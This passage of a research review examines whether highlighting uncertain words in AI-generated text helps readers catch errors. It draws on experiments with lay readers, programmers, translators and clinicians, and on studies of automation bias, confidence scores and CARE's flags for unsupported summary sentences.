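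ConfiDx defines uncertainty by whether the notes meet the diagnostic criteria, so its statements about uncertainty don't report its token probabilities. It could write "no history of cirrhosis is recorded" while giving every token a probability near 1. The statement also may not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. But a doctor can check it against the notes and the guideline, so it can be useful even if it isn't a faithful explanation.

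### The model's uncertainty and the note's hedging

A clinical note may also express its writer's uncertainty, as in "possible pneumonia", which is separate from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, studied how models respond to hedged wording, which they distinguish from confidence in the output. They ran pairs of texts through three small models, one expressing certainty and one expressing uncertainty, and compared the internal numbers at each layer:

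sensitivity of a layer = average distance between its numbers for the certain text and its numbers for the uncertain text

Sensitivity rose steadily through the layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, it increased from 2.7 at the first layer to 32.0 at the last. Sridhar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that later layers represent linguistic uncertainty more strongly.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about clinical notes. Although the paper's abstract describes clinical statements, the 3,114 pairs came from a collection of persuasive claims about topics such as online privacy. In each text, the model was asked to fill a gap with a strong word such as "must" (option A) or a weak one such as "might" (option B). The two texts in a pair differed only in the answer letter at the end, where the researchers also read the internal numbers. The distance could therefore partly reflect the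 difference between the letters "A" and "B". A control with two equally strong options, such as "must" and "have to", would show how much of the distance comes from the letters.

The rise through the layers is also hard to interpret because the numbers in the residual stream usually get larger from layer to layer, so the distance between two texts can grow even if their relative difference stays the same. MedBayes-Lite's variance score has the same problem.

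A more direct test would give the model two versions of a clinical sentence, one with "pneumonia" and one with "possible pneumonia". Researchers could check whether the model's draft kept the word "possible", and separately record the probability the model gave that word. A model that handled the hedge well would keep the word and often give it a high probability, which would make it pale on an uncertainty map.

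## How do highlights change what readers do?

Highlights that coincide with errors help only if readers check the highlighted words and correct the wrong ones. Readers might ignore the highlights, or check only the highlighted words. When Villavicencio and colleagues added word-level shading to medical answers, lay readers agreed with the AI more often but were no more likely to be right. Experiments with programmers, translators and shoppers suggest that the effect depends on which words are highlighted and how easily readers can check them.

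### Shaded words in medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They accepted only people who had used language models and excluded anyone with a medical job. The final sample was 192 people, 48 in each of four groups.

Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI answer to each, which the researchers had prepared. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. In one wrong answer, the AI wrote that US regulators had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. Before answering, participants could follow the links below the AI's answer or search the web in a side panel.

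One group saw plain text. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. The fourth saw words shaded by token probability and could adjust a threshold.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
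| Plain text | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| One score per answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 | 3.50 |
| One score per argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 | 3.44 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 | 3.62 |

Only the shaded words significantly changed agreement, raising it by 5.6 percentage points, or about 22 of the group's 384 answers. The differences in accuracy were not significant. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers, but the shading did not.

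The shading also had no significant effect on how often people checked. Those who saw it searched the web on 35% of the questions the AI got right and 37% of those it got wrong, so the red words did little to direct searches towards the errors. The group with the diagram checked less overall than the plain-text group, following links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. But its searches were better targeted, since it searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right.

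Agreement can rise without any change in accuracy because half of the AI's answers were wrong:

accuracy = ½ × agreement with right answers + ½ × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

Shading raised readers' agreement with the model's right answers from 82.7% to 88.6%, and with its wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. The extra correct answers and extra mistakes almost cancel out.

If the AI were more accurate, with 90% of its answers right, and people responded to the shading in the same way, the shading would raise their accuracy from 79% to 84%. It would still raise the share of the AI's errors that they accept from 52% to 57%. A hospital might care more about those errors than about average accuracy, particularly if they could harm patients.

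### What the medical experiment leaves open

Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant interaction between shading and whether the AI was right, so the results do not establish that shading increases agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. A separate analysis in the same paper gives a larger increase for wrong answers (from 47.2% to 58.3%) than for right ones (from 82.0% to 88.1%). With only eight questions per person, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

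The increase in agreement could be due to chance. The researchers compared three displays with plain text on ten measures per question. With that many comparisons, one or two would probably be statistically significant even if no display had any effect.

The experiment also does not show how people would respond to accurate highlights. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, to reflect what current systems provide, and did not choose answers in which the red words were the wrong ones. If the false statement about spironolactone was pale, a participant who checked only the red words would have missed it.

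Comparisons between the three uncertainty displays are also hard to interpret. The word scores came from token probabilities, whereas the model generated the other scores as text when prompted. The groups also saw different kinds of graphics. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that using one method for all three would have been unrealistic, and they reviewed the answers to avoid obvious conflicts between the scores. Even so, something other than the level of detail may have caused the groups to behave differently. Comparing shaded words with plain text avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of seeing red words at all.

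Finally, the participants lacked the expertise to recognize many of the errors. One person reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Someone who already knew how doctors use spironolactone might have responded differently to the same shading.

Some participants described the shading as an "attention guide" that helped them decide what to verify, while others found it distracting "visual noise". One person wanted to double-check when an answer contained many red words, which suggests that the amount of red could serve as a warning about the whole answer. Across the displays, several people complained that they did not know how the system had calculated its uncertainty.

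### Improbable words and words that need changing

The choice of score made a large difference in an experiment with programmers. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 employees of a large technology company to correct errors in three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each program. Each person worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on the least probable tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to change.

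The researchers identified the likely changes by having nine other people correct the programs beforehand, six to each program. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the token-probability threshold at 0.694 so that both displays coloured about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per program | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
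| Tests the final program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| People who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting by token probability had no significant benefit on any measure. Programmers worked significantly faster when the highlights marked tokens likely to be changed than when they marked improbable tokens (p = 0.003). They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066), and the time limit may have hidden part of it. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly.

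One of the programs converted a number to base 7 and wrongly added a "0" to every result. The display based on token probabilities highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where Codex could have written something else. One participant said of these highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". The other display highlighted only the "0".

The edits followed a similar pattern. Programmers left 76.8% of the improbable tokens unchanged without highlighting and 73.9% with it. For tokens likely to be edited, the unchanged share fell from 53.5% without highlighting to 35.3% with it. Highlighting therefore seems to have prompted more edits mainly where programmers could see something worth changing.

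This was a best case for the highlights on likely changes, because they were based on corrections people had already made to the same programs. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on the edits that existing programming tools record. They also point out that programmers change some code only for style, and that an error nobody notices would never be highlighted. A medical system trained on clinicians' corrections to AI drafts would likewise miss the errors that no clinician notices.

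### Professional translators

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested highlights with people who correct machine-written text for a living. Of the 42 professional translators who took part, 24 did the main task, and the others made reference corrections or judged the results. The 24 corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Three translators in each language worked without highlights, and three worked with each of these kinds:

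- Human-made: passages that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.
- Trained detector: errors predicted by a model that had learned from human annotations.
- Model uncertainty: words whose log probabilities varied widely when the researchers ran the translation model ten times with Monte Carlo dropout.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for instance by deleting a "no" or swapping two numbers. After the main task, other translators counted the remaining errors in a sample of the text. The last two columns show the average number per translator. The unedited sample had 150 errors in Italian and 134 in Dutch.

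| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors fixed | Errors left, Italian | Errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 98 | 101 |
| Human-made | 65% | 63% | 44 | 120 |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% | 99 | 134 |
| Model uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 119 | 84 |

No kind of highlight consistently made translators faster, and differences between individual translators mattered more. The ranking by remaining errors also reversed between languages: Italian translations had the fewest errors with human-made highlights, and Dutch translations had the fewest with highlights based on model uncertainty. With three people in each group, one unusually careful or careless translator could account for much of this. Sarti and colleagues describe the overall differences between human-made and automatic highlights as modest, and conclude that greater accuracy may not be enough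 to make highlights useful.

The automatic highlights did mark real problems. In Italian, translators who corrected the same texts without highlights were 2.8 times as likely to change text that the uncertainty display would have highlighted as to change other text. The ratio was 6.0 for human-made highlights and 1.2 for random ones. In Dutch, the ratios were 1.8, 2.6 and 1.1.

Translators fixed more of the planted errors with any kind of highlight than with none. But they still left 40% of the planted errors uncorrected when the uncertainty display had highlighted all of them in both languages, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. The perfect detection rate may also overstate how well the display catches the translation model's own errors, because the planted errors did not come from the model and it might have been more confident in its own.

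Most of the translators who saw highlights said the highlights did not influence their editing or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called them distracting. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights missed errors. The results for planted errors suggest that the highlights helped more than the translators realized, so a hospital shouldn't evaluate such a display only by asking users whether they like it.

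### Colour-coded numbers in search answers

The most favourable result comes from a shopping experiment. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to pick the car with more cargo space for its length from each pair. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool based on GPT-3. The researchers chose GPT-3 over the newer GPT-3.5 because GPT-3 returned token probabilities.

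One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements with a token probability of 50% or less in red and the rest in green, and a third saw only the red highlights. All three groups did about equally well on the first two pairs of cars, where the tool was usually right. On the third pair, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement that had a low token probability. For that pair, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green and 53% of those who saw only red.

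The highlights worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. In the plain-text group, 19 people began by asking for the full comparison on both the second and third pairs, and two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question each time. In the groups with highlights, 5 of the 24 people who began this way asked one on the second pair, when the tool was right, and 15 of 31 asked one on the third, when it was wrong. The extra questions took them some time.

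But Spatharioti and colleagues had arranged for low confidence and error to coincide. They gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair. A wrong number was therefore likely to be red, and a participant who asked again would get the right one. The experiment shows that people can use a good warning, but not that token probabilities normally provide one. The researchers also caution that these probabilities do not correspond perfectly to errors.

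The display was also much simpler than shading across several paragraphs of medical text. It coloured only the measurements, which decided the answer and which participants could check with one more query. The closest clinical equivalent would be a display that highlighted only doses and linked each one to the patient's medication list. A doctor could check a highlighted "50 mg" in seconds, but shading the whole text can also mark words like "however", which contain nothing to check.

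As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the shopping experiment, although Microsoft cites it in its design guidance on highlighting. Other favourable findings concern people's opinions more than their decisions. For instance, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tests designs that colour text from red to green by estimated factuality, and reports significant effects on ratings of trust and ease of checking.

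A larger experiment on decisions was less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Some saw the advice with uncertain tokens highlighted, some saw it with a warning to verify it, and some saw advice that hinted at the answer without stating it.

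These measures tended to reduce people's reliance on bad advice, but also on good advice. Of the three, highlighting affected reliance the least, and it worsened participants' opinions of the advice. Bo and colleagues note that readers must know the highlights show uncertainty about tokens, not meaning, to interpret them properly. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), summarizes this experiment but does not repeat it.

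Bo and colleagues' results make it harder to conclude that highlighting generally increases agreement. They may differ from Villavicencio and colleagues' results because Bo's participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while Villavicencio's saw the AI's answer first. The tasks and displays also differed, so neither result can replace the other.

### Two explanations for the added agreement

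If the increase in agreement is real, readers may be assuming that the red words mark everything the system is uncertain about, and that the pale text is therefore reliable. Alternatively, highlighting may make the system seem more honest and careful than one that marks no uncertainty, which could lead readers to trust its conclusion more, regardless of which words are red.

The interviews with programmers provide the most direct evidence for the all-clear effect. Several of the programmers interviewed by Vasconcelos and colleagues assumed that unhighlighted code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." *SpanUQ* warns that readers of a partly highlighted answer may reasonably infer that someone has checked the rest. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats confidently.

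What people did is less clear than what they said. With highlights on likely changes, programmers left 87.1% of the other tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in the programs without highlights. This looks like an all-clear effect, but the tokens without highlights were also less likely to need changing. A fairer comparison uses the same tokens in both conditions. The published percentages imply that the highlighted tokens made up about 23% of the code. Programmers working without highlights left 53.5% of those tokens unchanged, so they must have left about 87% of the others unchanged:

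(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) ÷ 0.77 = 87

By this rough estimate, leaving a token pale made almost no difference to whether programmers edited it. The estimate covers all tokens, most of which were correct, so it could hide an effect on the few pale tokens that were wrong.

The base 7 program had an error of that sort. Besides having an extra "0", it lacked code for a special case, and a highlight can't mark missing code. Three of the nine people who saw a highlight only on the "0" submitted the program without fixing the special case, as did three of the ten with highlights on improbable tokens and two of the eleven with no highlights. These numbers are too small and too close to establish that highlights led people to assume the rest of the code was correct. Among those who missed the special case, people with a highlight only on the "0" finished in 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for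 people with no highlights. This may mean that some stopped looking once they had fixed the "0".

The translators' results are mixed too. The trained detector failed to highlight three of the planted errors in either language. One of these was corrected by all six translators who worked without highlights but by only half of those using the detector, as an all-clear effect would predict. The other two were wrong acronyms, which translators using the detector corrected more often than those without highlights (25% against 0%, and 33% against 17%). One of the acronyms was in the same passage as another planted error that the detector highlighted in Italian, which may have drawn attention to both.

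There is less support for the explanation that highlights make a system seem more honest, at least in what people report. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in confidence in the AI's answers. The groups also did not differ in their ratings of the system afterwards, including its competence and whether they would use it again. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants rated the tool's reliability at 4.1 out of 5 with plain text, 4.0 with red and green highlights, and 3.8 with red alone, but these differences were not significant either.

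*PaperTrail* (2026), however, describes an experiment in which people's ratings and behaviour differed. The 26 participants used a language model to answer questions about research papers. A display that linked the model's claims to evidence lowered their trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. The paper suggests that the display's openness may have made the whole system seem more trustworthy, which offset the doubts about the model. It also suggests that learning an unfamiliar display may have left people less time to edit their text.

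Highlights could also reassure readers even when they are unrelated to uncertainty. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights the facts in a question that support its answer. The paper raises the concern that these highlights could mislead people into accepting wrong answers. Readers may take careful-looking highlights as a sign of careful work.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate the two by showing people the same wrong answer with different words shaded. Each display would include the same explanation of the colours. The table gives the expected change in agreement compared with plain text:

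| Shading on a wrong answer | If pale text acts as an all-clear | If the display seems candid |
|---|---|---|
| The false claim is pale and other words are dark | Increase | Increase |
| The false claim is dark and other words are pale | Decrease | Increase, unless readers heed the warning |
| Random words are dark | Increase only when the false claim is pale | Increase wherever the dark words fall |

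Random shading is the most informative test. A reader who finds the system candid may still take dark shading on a claim as a warning, so a decrease in the middle row would not rule out an effect of perceived candour. With random shading, researchers could compare many versions of the same answer and see whether agreement depended on how darkly the false claim was shaded.

Researchers could also show readers several shaded answers and then a plain one from the same assistant. If shading makes the assistant seem candid, that impression should carry over to the plain answer. If readers instead use the contrast between dark and pale words to decide which words are safe to trust, the effect should disappear, because the plain answer has no such contrast.

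Recording which claims people check would help. If people take pale text to mean that a claim is safe, they should check a pale claim less often than the same claim in plain text, and check dark claims at least as often. If the system seems candid, they might check all claims less often. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded links and searches for each question, but a search about spironolactone doesn't show which sentence prompted it. Eye tracking, or a separate source link for every claim, would give more precise data.

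Researchers could still use the existing data to check how darkly the central false claim was highlighted in each of the four wrong answers, and whether agreement rose mainly where the highlighting was pale. If it rose just as much where the highlighting was dark, it would seem less likely that readers agreed more because they took pale highlighting as an all-clear, although four answers are too few for a firm conclusion.

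## What is known about clinicians in particular?

Searches in December 2026 found no controlled study in which clinicians read text with its uncertain words shaded. The closest evidence about the shading itself still comes from experiments with lay readers, programmers and translators. The evidence about clinicians is indirect and comes mostly from studies of AI suggestions about medical images, some of which added a confidence score or a heatmap. Clinicians might do better than lay readers with shaded text because they can recognize an implausible dose whether or not it is shaded. But in other tasks, expertise has only partly protected them from an AI's mistakes.

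Clinicians say they want to know how uncertain a model is. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a 2023 survey, the model's uncertainty got more "strongly agree" answers than any other kind of explanation, though the difference was not significant.

### Following wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

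| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions. Experience helped a lot when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The two columns cover different mammograms, so harder images could explain part of the gap.

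In an AI-written draft, the text itself is the suggestion, and the shading would have to counteract the reader's tendency to accept it. An error in pale text might get even less attention than it would in plain text, because readers could treat the pale shading as an all-clear. Among the studies of clinicians, the most similar result comes from an eye-tracking study of mammography, which AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the images less.

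Physicians can also follow bad advice from a language model. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Some physicians received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors, and they scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite their training. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both a benefit and a harm.

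Clinicians can also rely too little on a model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, so nobody yet knows how large or lasting the harm is.

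### When the system gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether physicians would notice an AI system failing. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students. They used the system to help classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that it was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten. In the last set, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different heart sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

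The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%.

Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the AI's answer. This was meant to keep them thinking independently, but on the last ten recordings their final answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment, so many must have abandoned a correct answer. They also became less confident in those initial answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

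The decline was unusually fast and severe. It also always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed. A slower decline might be even harder to notice.

An uncertainty highlight can get worse in the same way, for example if a vendor replaces the language model, or a hospital changes its note templates or begins treating different patients. The page would still have dark and pale words on it, and a doctor would have little chance of detecting the change from her own experience. Suppose she checks 30 highlighted phrases a week and about four (14%) are wrong. If that share halved, she would find about two. But even if the highlighting had not changed, she would find two or fewer in about one week in five by chance. She also would not see the errors that the highlighting had begun to miss.

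Someone would have to read whole drafts, including the pale text, to detect the change. Hegselmann and colleagues' figures imply that an auditor would need 9 to 13 hours to read the roughly 44 model-written summaries that contain 50 unsupported spans. If the highlighting had once covered 80% of such spans and now covered 50%, it would mark about 25 of the 50 instead of 40, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

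Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers, who can track a system across many patients, share this monitoring. They also suggest that AI systems display uncertainty indicators to help physicians notice malfunctions. These indicators would help only if they changed when the system malfunctioned. In the simulated emergency cases with missing medical histories, for example, token probabilities changed much less than accuracy did.

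### Confidence scores

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each AI output could reduce automation bias. The studies in which clinicians saw such scores give only limited support to this idea.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to grade 115 larynx biopsies twice, once with an AI tool and once without, at least two weeks apart. For each slide, the tool showed its predicted grade, a heatmap, a confidence percentage and a label of "high" or "low" confidence. The confidence score was the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely grades, the same calculation as the top-two margin for words.

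Overall, accuracy for invasive cancer rose from 90.2% to 92.7% with the tool. But in 312 assisted readings of slides with invasive cancer, the pathologists missed the cancer 35 times, and in 19 of those readings the tool had missed it too. The 19 readings involved six slides, all of which the tool had labelled as low confidence. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when reading the slide without the tool.

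The warning was on the right slides, but some pathologists followed the prediction anyway. The less experienced ones accepted predictions that were far from the truth, such as a prediction of healthy tissue, while two head and neck specialists settled on a diagnosis closer to cancer. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that a written guide and a video tutorial did not prepare the pathologists well enough, and they propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions. Shading on a word would be easier to overlook than a label on a whole slide.

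Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence scores with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who diagnosed breast ultrasound images in five stages of ten images each. The clinicians began without AI, then saw the AI's diagnosis, then the probability of each possible diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour. In the last stage, the display also marked areas of high and low confidence within the image, the nearest equivalent to a word-level map.

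When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. Images on which the model was uncertain were probably harder for people as well, so appropriate caution may not be the only reason for these differences. The clinicians also all went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

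The evidence on high scores is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the measured increase was 0.10 points on a five-point scale and was not significant (p = 0.169). It also states that high confidence reduced accuracy through overreliance. In the published results, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low confidence (p = 0.675). The larger difference has a much higher p-value, even though the two estimates are about equally precise for every other outcome, so two of the numbers may have been swapped. If the estimates were swapped, high confidence lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. If the p-values were swapped, high confidence had no significant effect on accuracy.

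Rezaeian and colleagues found no significant difference in stress or mental demand between marking areas of high and low confidence and showing the diagnosis alone. They did not compare accuracy between the stages, so their results don't show whether a map of uncertainty within an image helps clinicians find errors.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When given information about the AI's uncertainty, they took 39 seconds per review instead of 45 and rated their trust in the outlines 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2. Faster and more trusting review is an improvement only if the physicians still catch the bad outlines, which neither measure shows.

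### Heatmaps that reveal the mistake

A 2023 randomized study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed that a display can contain a clear sign of a problem without helping clinicians act on it. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

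According to Healthcare Dive, a standard AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, which was not a significant improvement.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heatmaps exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw that a model had used bone density to diagnose pneumonia had good reason to ignore the diagnosis. The clinicians either did not understand what the colours meant or did not let them outweigh the diagnosis. Uncertainty shading would be harder to interpret than these heatmaps, because a word can be dark when the model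 is choosing between synonyms, when the chart is missing information or when the model has made a real error.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but made no further significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.34).

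Other extra information seems to have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians read how developers had validated a model that predicted outcomes for blood cancer patients. They then rated the model as more reliable, but most could not describe the validation. This fits the idea that people can trust a display because it seems candid, whatever it contains. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in oncology, found that checking a model's advice claim by claim made clinicians trust the advice more. A hospital would also want to know whether clinicians placed that extra trust in the correct claims.

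### Flagging sentences with a guarantee

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks whole sentences instead of words. The system puts a red flag on a summary sentence that the source may not support, and a blue flag on a source sentence that seems important but that the summary seems to leave out. The blue flags provide a way to mark omissions, which leave no word in the summary to shade.

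CARE uses another model, GPT-5-mini, to compare each summary sentence with the source five times and rate it each time as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). CARE flags the sentence if its average rating is at or below a threshold. It doesn't use the token probabilities of the model that wrote the summary.

The statistical guarantee comes from how CARE sets the threshold:

1. Take n documents with summaries in which a stronger model, GPT-5, has labelled the unsupported sentences. Clinicians could supply these labels instead.
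2. For each possible threshold, count the summaries that would have at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. Call these failures.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (failures + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no more than the target, α.

With 350 summaries and a target of 15%, the threshold can allow up to 51 failures. CARE also counts the next summary as a failure, which makes 52 out of 351, or 14.8%. If that summary comes from the same population as the other 350, it is no more likely to fail than any of them, so the chance that it contains an unflagged unsupported sentence is at most 15% on average.

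A clinician could easily overestimate this guarantee. Up to 15 in 100 summaries may contain an unsupported sentence with no flag, so unflagged text still needs checking. The guarantee holds only on average across all documents, so the failure rate could be much higher for one specialty or type of patient. It also depends on GPT-5's labels being right and on new documents resembling those used to set the threshold. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short discharge records and tested it on long ones, 17.5% of the summaries failed. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the procedure whenever its documents changed.

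The guarantee also places no limit on false flags, so a system that flagged every sentence would satisfy it. When the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that a hospital could run itself, CARE met the target on two datasets only by flagging every sentence. With GPT-5-mini, CARE flagged 8% to 24% of sentences across five kinds of medical text and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Those figures imply that between about a fifth and a half of the flags were correct, a better rate than the one in seven calculated earlier for an illustrative word-level detector. However, flagging sentences is easier than flagging words, since the system doesn't have to locate the wrong word.

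The blue flags have a different guarantee: with 95% confidence, an average of at most 15% of a document's omissions go unflagged. To achieve this, CARE sets two thresholds together, one for how important a source sentence is and one for how likely the summary is to have left it out. The guarantee requires at least 19 labelled documents. With n documents, a system that missed the 15% target could still show no failures with a probability of up to 0.85^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 19.

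To meet the target, CARE flagged 26% to 29% of source sentences for chest X-rays and clinic visits, but 62% to 72% for longer documents such as hospital records and research articles. In one set of discharge records, that came to 236 sentences per patient, which hardly narrows down where to look.

### Did the flags help clinicians?

Bedi and colleagues also compared reviews with and without CARE's flags. This was a controlled study of clinicians reading marked-up text, so it is closer to word-level highlighting than the imaging studies are. But it was small, and its three clinicians were co-authors of the paper. Each reviewed 25 summaries, some of which were randomly chosen to come with flags. The clinicians highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, and then edited the summary.

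| Share of true omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by CARE or highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Highlighted by the clinician but not flagged | – | 22.3% |

The main result is that the share of omissions found rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the flags, but a flagged omission counted as found even if the clinician ignored the flag. The increase would have been nearly the same if the clinicians had paid no attention to the flags, assuming that the clinicians and the flags missed omissions independently. The clinicians would still have missed 49.6% of the omissions and the flags 43.3%, so both would have missed 21.5% (0.496 × 0.433), leaving 78.5% found.

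The clinicians' own highlights are a better measure of their behaviour. These rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, and all three clinicians improved, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The clinicians highlighted about two thirds of the true omissions that CARE had flagged (38.0 of the 56.7 percentage points). They may have disagreed that the other omissions mattered, or seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already flagged.

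The flags apparently did not improve the summaries themselves. When GPT-5 checked the edited versions, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinicians had flags. In the reviews with flags, clinicians removed or rewrote 51% of the unsupported sentences that had a red flag and 58% of those that did not. But the flags did not lengthen the reviews, which averaged 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without.

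The quality of the flags may partly explain this. Only 17.7% of the blue flags were true omissions, although the clinicians' own highlights were no more precise, at 15.2%. The flags also came from an earlier version of CARE, so the results don't directly measure the version with the published error rates. One clinician said they relied less on the flags because they rewrote most summaries from scratch.

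### How clinicians edit expressions of doubt

Clinicians already mark doubt in their notes with words such as "likely" or "possible". *Possible or Definite?* tested how well three models preserve such words. It used 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt, graded at five levels. The models often preserved fewer than half of the original expressions and had trouble distinguishing neighbouring levels.

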